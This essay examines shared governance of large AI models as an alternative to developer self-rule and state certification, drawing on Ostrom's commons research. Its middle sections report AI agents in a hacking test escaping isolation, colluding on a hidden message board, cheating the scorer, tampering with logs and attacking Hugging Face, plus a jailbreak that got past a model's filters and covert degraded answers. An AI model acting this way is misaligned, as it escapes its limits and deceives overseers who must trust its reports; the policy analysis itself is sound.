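# Shared governance of widely used AI models: users, consortia and multi-stakeholder bodies as alternatives to developer trust and state certification

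## What would be governed, and what counts as trustworthy operation?

Under shared governance, several people or organisations make decisions about an AI model jointly, rather than leaving them to the developer or the state alone. The models in question are mostly large language models, which learn patterns from enormous quantities of text and other material and then answer questions, write, program and, increasingly, carry out tasks for users. A handful of companies own and run the popular ones. Their users can mostly rely on either the company's word or, where a government gives one, an official approval. Proposals for shared governance would add another basis for trust, and they include cooperatives of users, agreements among rival companies, and councils that give seats to several kinds of interested party.

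### Who uses these models, and who supplies them

OpenAI's ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, and more than 100 million people pay for it, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). Google reported 950 million monthly users for its Gemini app in its *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026), and its chief executive said in late October that the app had reached one billion, according to the Associated Press's *Google misses revenue expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading* (2026). Meta's assistant, which is built into WhatsApp and Instagram, passed a billion monthly users in 2025, and Meta has given no total since, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*.

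These numbers are hard to compare because OpenAI counts weekly users and its rivals count monthly users. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, publishes no user total; it disclosed about 40 million customers when it went public in November 2026, without separating consumers from businesses. The market-data firm Sensor Tower uses one method for every app. It estimated that in May 2026 ChatGPT had 1.1 billion monthly users, Gemini 662 million (Google's own figure that month was 900 million) and Claude 245 million. Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* gives the matching market shares as 27.7% for Gemini, 10.3% for Claude, and under 5% for each of the others. Each share appears to be the app's users divided by the total for all apps, so someone who uses two assistants counts twice. By that calculation ChatGPT had about 46%, and the three companies together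 held roughly 84% of the market.

Use is also getting heavier. Sensor Tower (2026) projected that people would spend 36 billion hours in generative AI apps in the first half of 2026, up from 17.2 billion a year earlier. That is about 200 million hours a day. App figures leave out the use of models inside other companies' products. In *The Work Now Within Reach*, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Friar (2026), counted 2.5 million businesses among the company's customers, and some of them build their own services on its models.

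Industry produced more than 90% of notable AI models in 2025, according to Stanford University's AI Index, cited in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control* (Daly, 2026). Universities and public bodies made few of them, partly because only a few firms and states can get the computing clusters needed to train frontier models.

### The parts of a model service

The ChatGPT or Claude that people use is a running service, and its operator can change it a good deal without altering the underlying model. The core of the model is its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and whoever holds them can run, copy or alter the model. Written behaviour rules, such as OpenAI's published Model Spec, describe how the company wants the model to act and guide its training. The system prompt is a block of instructions that the operator puts before each conversation, usually out of the user's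 sight. Safety filters are separate programs that examine requests and answers and can stop or redirect them. The service also needs inference hardware, the chips and data centres on which the trained model runs to answer requests. An update schedule sets when new weights replace the old and when an old version is no longer offered.

With a proprietary model, one company decides nearly all of this. Friar writes that OpenAI's strategy covers data centres, chips, software, models and products, and that the company manages "those choices together". Suppliers such as Nvidia and AMD have some influence over the hardware. A business that builds on a model through the developer's programming interface normally writes its own system prompt, within the developer's limits. An ordinary user can pick from a menu of models and state some preferences about tone. With an open-weight model, which anyone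 may download and run, the developer makes the weights, but whoever runs the service chooses the prompt, the filters, the hardware and when to update. That operator's customers may see no more of these decisions than ChatGPT's users do.

### One request, from question to answer

Suppose a subscriber asks an assistant for help with some code. The operator could change something at each step below without the subscriber noticing.

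1. The app joins the question to the earlier conversation and the system prompt, and sends the whole to the company's servers. The operator can rewrite the system prompt at any time, and the screen looks the same afterwards.

2. Safety filters examine the request. On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which came out in June 2026, automated checks run on every request, as Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier Fallback & Billing*, explain. The checks block offensive hacking techniques, some biology, and attempts to extract the model's summarised thinking. Their strictness is adjustable. Anthropic set them conservatively at launch, and Anthropic has revised them since. On other models the company sends some risky requests to a weaker model and blocks others outright, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*.

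3. A router may choose which model answers. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, the name covered several models behind a router that switched to slower, deeper reasoning when a request seemed to need it, as Fortune (2025) reported. A month later OpenAI began testing a second kind of routing, for emotional and sensitive conversations. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced that the switch happens message by message and that a user who asks will learn which model is active. Those who didn't ask got no notice, according to The Decoder, and at the time they couldn't turn the switching off, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*.

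4. Chips compute the answer. Here the operator can change the serving software, the kind of chip, the numerical precision of the weights and the amount of reasoning it allows per question. Friar reports that better serving software cut OpenAI's serving costs by 20%, and that the company plans to start using a chip of its own design by the end of 2026. Savings like these need not make answers any worse. A user just has no ready way to find out.

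5. The operator can also weaken the answer itself. For some requests about building advanced AI, Claude Fable 5 at first gave deliberately poorer help and showed no sign of doing so, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic estimated that this would touch about 0.03% of traffic.

6. The company keeps a record. Anthropic retains Fable 5 requests for 30 days for safety monitoring and does not train on them, according to WinBuzzer (2026). The operator fixes both the period and the purpose.

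As for the fifth step, Anthropic had disclosed the practice in the model's 319-page system card, the safety document published with a new model, which also stated that users would not see the measure. AI researchers and other users objected once they found the passage, and within days the company promised more transparency, Fortune (2026) later reported. The result, according to WinBuzzer, was a visible notice when Anthropic refuses a request or hands it to another model. Anthropic had a reason for the restriction, since its terms forbid using Claude to develop competing models. People objected mainly to the concealment, because they thought they should be told when a tool wouldn't do what they asked.

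### Three ways of deciding

*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) classifies governance by who has the right to make these choices. The owner has it in a market, the state has it under a regulator, and a community holds it collectively in a commons. A model service can be governed in the same three ways.

Under developer self-governance, the company that builds a model sets its own rules, applies them and can change them. In the Fable 5 episode, for example, Anthropic wrote, enforced and revised the restriction without needing any outside body to agree.

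Under state certification, a government body decides whether a model may be released or stay in service. Anthropic has proposed a version of this, in which a new agency could test the most advanced models and block a release that posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares that proposal with the positions of four other developers and finds little agreement. In 2023, Microsoft suggested licences for releasing models and for the data centres that train them. OpenAI wants an existing federal testing centre expanded but leaves open whether the centre could halt a release. Meta rejects review before release and would instead share partly trained models and technical staff with the government.

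Shared governance covers arrangements in which neither the developer nor the state decides alone. Garrido-Merchán's examples include the BigScience workshop, a collaboration of researchers that produced openly licensed language models on supercomputers to which public bodies had granted access. Interest in this third kind owes much to the failures of companies and governments, though it takes quite different forms depending on who sits at the table:

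- In a user community, the people who use or contribute to a system decide about it themselves. Data cooperatives work this way: members own the pool of data and control its analysis, much as the members of a credit union own their bank.
- In a consortium, organisations that are often competitors pool resources or adopt common rules by agreement. Hospitals or banks that jointly train a model, each keeping its own records at home, would be one.
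- In a multi-stakeholder body, several kinds of interested party hold seats. The Forest Stewardship Council, which sets standards for timber, divides its members' votes among environmental, social and economic chambers.

Some proposals combine features of a consortium and state certification. Google wants an industry-funded body under government supervision, to which developers would certify their own models before releasing a significantly more capable one. Pielemeier and colleagues note that Google frames this as certification, with no general government power to block releases. Finance has long had roughly similar bodies, called self-regulatory organisations.

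### Five tests

People trust services for many reasons, including habit, but a service is trustworthy in operation to the extent that those who depend on it don't have to take the operator's word for what it does, now and after each update. Five tests make this definition specific enough to check, and they apply equally to companies, ministries and cooperatives.

- Rules: those affected can see the rules and help change them.
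- Identity: the system running is the one described.
- Monitoring: someone independent checks behaviour.
- Sanctions: breaches have consequences.
- Continuity: the arrangement survives a change of owner, funding or political pressure.

Three of these come almost directly from Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who drew eight design principles from fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users had managed for generations. Her principles include letting most people affected by the rules take part in changing them, making monitors answer to the users, and matching penalties to the seriousness of the offence. Garrido-Merchán thinks the principle about changing rules most sharply separates a commons from a firm or a regulator. Identity and continuity have looser precedents in her list. One principle calls for clear boundaries around the resource, but users can't see a model's weights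 the way a fishing village can see its lake. Another calls for outside authorities to respect a community's right to organise, which covers political pressure but not a sale or a lost grant.

Publishing a rule is not enough to pass the rules test. Anyone could read the Fable 5 restriction, but the users it affected had no part in writing it. Daly, an artist and researcher, proposes a useful standard for public agencies that buy AI. The agency gives the people affected time to question the terms, then explains which of their concerns changed the final agreement. Without that explanation, it is hard to tell whether people influenced the agreement or were only consulted.

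Identity does not require a service to consist of one model, since a description can accurately cover the router and say when it switches. But descriptions go out of date. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* points out that a score taken without the safety filters describes a version the public can't use, while a score taken with them can become outdated because Anthropic can retune the filters at any time.

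Monitoring is hard when the behaviour is rare. If a restriction affects 0.03% of traffic, an outside tester sending requests that resemble ordinary use needs about 10,000 of them for a 95% chance of triggering it at least once, and a weakened answer would not be labelled as such. Testers who already suspect something can target their requests much better, as can anyone with access to the logs, which the operator holds.

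Users can punish a company by leaving. Sensor Tower measured a rise in ChatGPT uninstalls after OpenAI announced a partnership with the US Department of Defense in February 2026. Such departures hurt a company, but nobody decides how large the penalty is, and it may have little to do with how serious the breach was. A sanction in Ostrom's sense comes from other members or from officials who answer to them, and it starts small and increases with repeated breaches.

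Ordinary changes in ownership or funding test an arrangement's continuity. Anthropic, for example, acquired public shareholders in November 2026, and a project that runs on donated supercomputer time has to find more when the grant ends. An arrangement passes this test if its rules, its checks and its power to penalise still bind whoever is in charge after such a change.

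## Why not rely on the developer or the state?

Shared governance is slower than letting a company decide alone, and it has less force than a government order. It is justified only if developers and states fall short in ways that better managers or officials could not easily fix. Both have acted often enough since 2025 that there is a record to examine.

### The case for the developer

The company that built a model knows it best and can change it fastest. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Claude Fable 5 past its safeguards. The model identified software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code to exploit one. Within about three weeks, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, according to its report *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), though the filter also blocks more harmless coding requests. An outside body would have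 needed access to the model, the existing filters and the traffic to do the same work.

Companies can also set rules before legislatures do. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. In May 2025 it turned on filters for chemical and biological weapons content, to meet its own standard for models that might help someone make such weapons. In the announcement of the policy's third version, Anthropic also credits the policy with the adoption of broadly similar frameworks by OpenAI and Google DeepMind within months, and with later requirements in California, New York and the EU that developers publish such frameworks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls this a "Race to the Top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how he asked new recruits to tell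 the companies they had turned down which safety practice had drawn them to Anthropic, after which those companies took more interest in it.

Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which has a stake in this account, but the link to legislation has outside support. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, also treats company frameworks as a foundation for the later laws.

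### A promise its maker can withdraw

In the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic committed to pause developing and deploying its models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of capability. It dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from a more demanding list that it recommends to the whole industry and "cannot commit to following" alone.

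Anthropic's stated reason is a collective-action problem. Catastrophic risk depends on what every developer does, so if one paused while the others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace of development and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

The announcement adds two practical difficulties. First, it turned out to be hard to tell whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. A laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that stronger models exist by the time they end. Second, no single company may be able to implement the safeguards envisaged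 for the highest levels. A report by the research organisation RAND described the strictest security standard for model weights as "currently not possible".

These are respectable reasons, but Anthropic met the requirements it could meet without too much sacrifice, then rewrote the policy before reaching the ones that might have hurt it. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

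Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* accuses Anthropic of having "quietly gutted" its central safeguard. "Quietly" is unfair, because Anthropic published a long explanation the same day. But the users who had relied on the pause had no part in the decision. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in overseeing the company.

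By July, Anthropic had released four more versions of the policy. Not all of them loosened the rules, and the 29 April version gave the trust power to approve the choice of outside reviewers. Earlier, in 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of safety evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. The next version of the policy set the interval at six months, according to the company's log of changes. Anthropic said that rushing makes testing worse, which may well be true, but a regulated firm could not have moved the deadline itself.

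*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people should judge each change to a company's policy on its merits, and that a strong presumption against change makes companies afraid to admit mistakes. This is good advice for a company that wants a better policy, but it helps outsiders less. They often lack the information to judge the merits, and a commitment reassures them mainly because the company will keep it even when it would rather not.

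The revision soon had practical consequences. On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold for AI that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve, judging by the models it expected to build. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that a safety document dated one day earlier had concluded that Anthropic's newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner thinks both statements can be true, because the safety document assessed a single model and the investor statement was about where the company's research is heading.

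As written in February, Anthropic's rules call for more security research, fuller logs of its own development work and a risk report reviewed by an outsider when this point is reached. They oblige the company to delay only in special cases, such as when there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model.

Later in November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment, the match between a model's behaviour and what people intend. He said that no incident had prompted the decision. The company's shares rose 15.9% that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, which suggests that the delay did not put investors off, though one day's trading in a newly listed stock is weak evidence. The delay supports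 the case for developer self-governance, but Anthropic chose its length and will decide whether the delay has achieved enough by January.

A company can also fail to follow a rule it still supports. Grok is the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X. For a few hours on 14 May 2025, it kept raising the subject of "white genocide" in South Africa, even when someone asked for a baseball player's statistics (404 Media, *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?*, 2025). xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt. Somebody had bypassed the company's review process for such changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

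xAI had given the same explanation for an incident that February, The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) noted. This time it posted the prompts publicly and promised tighter checks and a monitoring team working around the clock. The published prompts let anyone read the instructions xAI says it uses. They don't prove that the running service uses them. And users caught the May change because the answers were absurd; a subtler edit could have lasted much longer.

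### An inspector who needs the company's evidence

If a company's word is not enough, the obvious remedy is an outside inspection. The best-documented attempt followed a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

In July 2026 OpenAI was running AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, through a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each agent was supposed to work in its own isolated environment, but about 1,200 of them traded information on an unauthorised message board. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents worked out a universal way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept their cheats, partly by tampering with logs. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking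 incident* (2026), roughly 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, while earlier accounts had put the number at one or two.

The public learned the true scale because OpenAI let three outsiders investigate. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent a total of six days at the company's offices. METR (2026) states that, apart from the removals noted in its report, OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to the conclusions. This is a good result for a voluntary inspection, because the investigators were credible and their findings embarrassed OpenAI.

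OpenAI also set limits on the investigation. It defined the incident as lasting from 7 to 13 July, and the investigators concentrated on that week. Its agents had misbehaved earlier, during training, and after that week they compromised some of OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI published its own account on the same day, and Fortune's headline referred to what the company "still hasn't disclosed". The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR has since said a proper investigation would take: running every model involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff, and searching the training data for similar behaviour. For deeper work, METR would like to remove parts of the training data and see whether the behaviour changes.

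The developer holds every item on that list, so even an honest, expert and well-funded inspector may see only what the company chooses to show. More expertise would not solve this, but a legal right of entry might. Mackenzie Arnold of the legal research group LawAI drew that conclusion from the recent failures, calling for mandatory reporting of incidents and the power to investigate serious ones.

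### The case for the state

A state can force an unwilling company to comply, and it can bind all the companies at once, which would remove Anthropic's reason for dropping the pause. Its officials also answer, at least indirectly, to voters. Developers increasingly agree that they need binding rules from the state. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei now wants legislation that would let regulators block both commercial releases and internal training.

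On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Participation was voluntary, and the order expressly created no licensing requirement. Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have imposed one without a statute.

Ten days later the Commerce Department took another route and sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this step unprecedented. The letter covered access by any foreign national anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access to Fable 5, which had been public for three days, and to its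 less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.

Amazon's finding triggered the directive. Anthropic protested in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. Anthropic's tests later showed that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. The government had helped test the safeguards in the weeks before launch, and Anthropic reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre judged both the old and the new versions extraordinarily strong.

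That account comes from the company with the most to lose, but the government said little to counter it. The government had not made the letter public at the time, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, told Congress in July that no other agency had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require such a review. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models were available again on 1 July, though Mythos 5 only to selected organisations.

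### Approval as leverage

When Anthropic announced the return of the models, it said it would give the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, lend technical staff to the evaluators, and provide "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. The company presented part of this as a continuation of existing work, so it is uncertain how much of it resulted from the suspension. The James Madison Institute, a think tank in Florida, argues that the question will come up again. If the executive branch can keep a company from earning revenue from a model, officials can ask for concessions that no law requires, and the next concessions may have nothing to do with safety.

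OpenAI responded more quietly to the same pressure. On 26 June it confirmed that it would first release GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted, but it objected to this becoming the "long-term default" (RANE, *From Laissez Faire to Licensing*, 2026). By early August the administration had reportedly settled its voluntary framework and declined to publish it, so the public cannot read the terms companies face (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*).

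Whether politics drove the June suspension is harder to establish. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that it did, mostly because the administration had been feuding with Anthropic for most of a year. The feud makes a political motive plausible but doesn't establish one, since officials may simply have been alarmed by a bypass they did not fully understand.

The dispute between Anthropic and the US government has produced firmer findings. Anthropic had publicly insisted on contractual limits to the government's use of its models, mainly over mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In March 2026 the government declared the company a supply-chain risk under two separate statutes, a label that lets it bar its contractors from using Anthropic's products. Anthropic sued twice, with conflicting results. In August a federal court in California ruled that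 one designation was invalid and that it unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for its speech. In late September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other by two votes to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that one valid designation is enough to expose contractors who rely on Claude.

The appeals court's reasoning bears on who should control a model. The government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate ClaudeGov, the version of Claude it supplies to agencies, after deployment. The majority found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory push updates to it. The same control let Anthropic repair Fable 5 in weeks, but it is a danger to a customer that distrusts the company. Ordinary users have as much reason to worry about it as the Pentagon has, and far less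 power to respond.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing likely because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation stands until the full court acts. Courts can therefore correct a government that uses its approval to punish, but the correction takes many months and may not come.

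### Europe's written powers

The European Union was more orderly and passed a statute first, the AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, restrict its sale and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers knew these powers and penalties in advance, which was not true of the June directive.

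The EU AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development work on a model before the model goes on the market. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation in 2026, so a company in that position can argue that the law does not cover the episode. The counter-argument is that the same provision keeps testing "in real world conditions" within the Act's reach, and the attack targeted another company's servers. But the drafters had in mind planned trials outside the laboratory, and nobody planned this attack. If the exemption does hold, European inspectors will have strong powers over the service people use but much weaker ones over the development and testing that precede its release.

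### Whom the public trusts

Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that about six in ten American adults had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. About as many doubted that the government would regulate it effectively. Smaller majorities of the AI experts surveyed shared each doubt.

People also trust some states more than others. In a second Pew survey from 2025, covering 25 countries, a median of just over half of people trusted the EU to regulate AI, compared with a little over a third for the United States and about a quarter for China. The survey predates the events of 2026. Pew also did not ask about a body run jointly by companies, users and governments, so the results are evidence of dissatisfaction with the existing choices but not of support for a new one.

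### A third way, and who would enforce it

The Just Security article proposes an "independent public interest layer of accountability" between companies and states. Its author, a founding member of the board that reviews Meta's content decisions, wants several bodies working at once, including oversight boards, civil-society watchdogs, academic laboratories and councils of users. They should choose their own members, take money from more than one company, publish whether anyone acted on their findings, and look for risks before harm occurs. The oversight boards should also be able to make binding decisions. Drawing on the two failures above, the article argues that companies enforce their rules when it suits them and governments regulate when it is politically useful, while a body that depends on neither would have less reason to act so selectively.

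The main objection to shared governance is that only states can compel developers to comply. A council of users cannot enter OpenAI's offices, read its logs or stop a release, and a developer can refuse to have an independent board. The funding proposal has the same weakness. It is based on the universal service fund, which pays for telephone and internet access in places that the market neglects. Telephone companies in the United States pay into that fund because federal law requires it, whereas a voluntary fund for AI oversight would draw money from the companies that least need oversight.

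The reply is strong, but it is about enforcement, which can be separated from judgement. A legislature can require every developer to admit an inspector and obey the inspector's findings without choosing the inspector or writing the findings. Proposals for state-credentialed private auditors work roughly this way. Anthropic's revised policy similarly suggests that third parties, possibly under national regulation, should decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems and whether the case is good enough.

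Even if a jointly run body had a sound statute, independent members and full access to the evidence, the government backing it could still use another law to get from a developer what the body had refused. In June the administration had an order that disclaimed any power to license models, and it turned to export law instead.

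## When do people govern a shared resource well without an owner or a state?

The argument that only a state can hold developers to their promises is an instance of the older idea that people who share a valuable resource will ruin it unless an owner or a government stops them. Garrett Hardin, an American ecologist, gave the idea its best-known form in 1968. Since then, Elinor Ostrom and many others have studied fisheries, forests, canals and laboratory games to find out when it is true. Whether an AI model is similar enough to a fishery for their findings to apply is a separate question.

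### Hardin's pasture

*The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) describes a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps everything it earns, while the damage from overgrazing falls on everyone who uses the pasture. If ten herdsmen share the pasture, and an extra cow earns its owner $100 but does $150 of damage to the grazing, the owner bears a tenth of the damage, $15, and comes out $85 ahead. But if all ten add a cow, each gains $100 and loses $150. This can happen even if none of them is stupid or unusually greedy. A herdsman who sees the ruin coming gains nothing by holding back alone, because his neighbours' cows will eat the grass he saved.

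Hardin used the pasture as an illustration in an essay about population growth and did not study a real one. He proposed either dividing a commons into private property or keeping it public and rationing entry. He also wrote of "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", which leaves room for herdsmen to make their own rules, but policymakers mostly remembered the choice between an owner and a state.

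Ostrom pointed out that Hardin had described a pasture with no rules about who may use it or how much each person may take, a situation economists call open access. A lake or a pasture is a common-pool resource because it is hard to keep people out and because one person's catch or grazing leaves less for others, but people can still make rules for its use. Many real pastures belong to a village that decides who may graze animals there and how many. In 1998 Hardin conceded that his essay's most serious mistake was leaving out the word "unmanaged".

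Governments that missed the distinction sometimes caused the overuse they wanted to prevent. *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom, 1998) describes how many developing countries nationalised their land and water in the 1950s and 1960s. Local limits on use lost their legal force, and governments lacked the money and staff to enforce new ones, so in practice the resources were open to everyone.

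Ostrom also cites a comparison by Wai Fung Lam of more than 100 irrigation systems in Nepal. Systems that farmers built from mud, rock and timber and ran themselves produced more crops than systems that national agencies ran with concrete and iron headworks. One likely reason is that a crude dam needs constant repair. Farmers near the top of the canal need the labour of those at the bottom, so they have to leave them some water. A permanent dam needs less repair, so the farmers at the bottom lose that bargaining power.

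### The dilemma in numbers

With her colleagues James Walker and Roy Gardner, Ostrom turned the pasture into a game that eight people play at computer terminals for money. In each round every player receives some tokens, 10 in some sessions and 25 in others, and splits them between two uses. A token in the safe use earns 5 cents. If the group puts X tokens in total into the shared pool, the pool pays out

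23X − 0.25X² cents,

and each player's share is proportional to the tokens he or she put in. A pool token therefore earns 23 − 0.25X cents. Every additional token lowers the return on all the others by a quarter of a cent, just as every additional cow leaves less grass for the rest.

The group's surplus is the pool's total return minus the 5 cents that each token in it could have earned safely. For X tokens, that is 18X − 0.25X² cents. One more token adds about 18 − 0.5X cents, so the surplus is largest at X = 36, where it is 648 − 324 = 324 cents.

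A self-interested player ignores the losses their tokens cause the other seven. For a player with x tokens in the pool, another token earns 18 − 0.25X above the safe return and lowers the return on those x tokens by 0.25x. The player therefore stops adding tokens when 18 − 0.25X − 0.25x = 0, which means X + x = 72. If all eight players reason this way, X = 8x, so 9x = 72 and each puts in 8 tokens. The total is 64, and the surplus is 1,152 − 1,024 = 128 cents, about 40% of the maximum. This is the Nash equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing only their own number of tokens.

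| Tokens in the pool | Return per pool token | Surplus | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 (best for the group) | 14 cents | 324 cents | 100% |
| 64 (self-interest) | 7 cents | 128 cents | 40% |
| 72 | 5 cents | 0 | 0% |

The more tokens a player holds, the more they can gain by cheating. If everyone else keeps to the best joint plan, an average of 4.5 tokens each, a player with 10 tokens does best by putting in all 10 and gains about 36 cents in that round. A player with 25 tokens does best by putting in about 20 and gains about 62 cents.

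### What players did when they could talk or punish

Thomas Hobbes wrote in 1651 that covenants without the sword are but words. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner tested this in *Covenants with and without a Sword* (1992) by letting players talk, fine one another, or do both. Ostrom summarised the results of this research programme in a 1998 paper.

When players could neither talk nor punish, groups with 10 tokens each earned 37% of the maximum surplus, close to the predicted 40%. Groups with 25 tokens each earned −3%, less than if they had left the pool alone. Few individuals invested the predicted 8 tokens. Many said they invested more when the pool had paid over 5 cents in the last round and less when it had not, so the total swung up and down.

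In the talking sessions, players met face to face before each round to discuss what to do, then chose in private. Afterwards they could see the group's total but not what each player had chosen, and nobody enforced any agreement. Groups with 10 tokens earned close to 100% of the maximum, although standard game theory predicts that this kind of talk should change nothing. Players broke their agreements in only 19 of 368 opportunities, and an angry remark to the whole group was often enough to make a cheat keep to the agreement again. Groups with 25 tokens, where cheating was more profitable, also improved a great deal but ended further from the maximum.

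All the remaining treatments used 25 tokens:

| What players could do | Share of the maximum surplus | Broken agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor punish | −3% | no agreement to break |
| Pay to fine one another | 39%, but the cost of fining wiped out the gain | no agreement to break |
| Talk before every round | 62% | 13% |
| Talk once, then fine | 85%, or 69% after the cost of fining | not given |
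| Choose their own rules and fines: the four groups that agreed on some | 93% | 4% |
| The same choice: the two groups that did not agree | 56% | 42% |

The fining sessions also contradict the theory. Players paid between 5 and 20 cents to fine someone else between 10 and 80 cents. A purely self-interested person would never pay, since everyone shares the benefit, but players fined one another often. Most fines fell on heavy users of the pool. A few fell on light users, apparently as revenge by players who had been fined and suspected them. Without an agreement, players had no common standard for who deserved a fine.

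Groups that wrote their own rules did best, but the evidence for this is weaker than the 93% suggests. There were only six groups, all made up of experienced players, and the four that reached an agreement may have had more cooperative members to begin with. The evidence for the effect of talking is stronger, because the experimenters decided which groups could talk.

Later experiments also found that communication helps, but they gave less support for punishment. In 2010, researchers at Arizona State and Indiana universities, including Ostrom, had players gather tokens by moving figures around a shared screen. Communication helped more than penalties, according to *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010). Cason and Gangadharan (2016), in *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, found that fines raised neither cooperation nor the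 yield from the pool, whether or not players could also talk. So the gain from adding fines to an agreement in the 1992 experiments may not hold generally.

The players had no history together, which makes what they achieved by talking more impressive. But their task was easier in other ways. They knew exactly how the pool worked, they all faced the same incentives, and no ninth player could join and take from it.

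### Eight features of commons that last

Ostrom drew her eight design principles from field cases rather than laboratory experiments. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she compared commons that had lasted with some that had failed, and the principles describe what the lasting ones had in common. Most of the cases below come from that book.

1. Clear boundaries. People know who may use the resource and where it ends. In Maine, the lobster fishers of each harbour traditionally treated a stretch of water as theirs, and a stranger who set traps there was likely to find the lines cut.

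2. Rules that fit local conditions, with costs in proportion to benefits. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule of 1517 let each villager send only as many cows to the summer pasture as he could feed through the winter. It tied a family's use of the common grass to its own hay, and anyone could check it by counting cows.

3. A say in changing the rules for most of the people they affect. In the northern Philippines, farmers' irrigation societies called zanjeras elect their own officers and set their own rules on water and work.

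4. Monitoring by the users, or by people who answer to them. Fishers in Alanya, Turkey, drew lots each September for named fishing spots, and every boat then moved along one spot a day. A captain whose turn had come at a good spot was sure to be there, and would notice an intruder without any patrol.

5. Graduated sanctions, which start small and rise with serious or repeated offences. In some Japanese villages, a patrol that caught a neighbour cutting grass out of season might ask only for a little cash or sake. Someone who kept offending could lose the right to use the commons, and in extreme cases the village could banish him.

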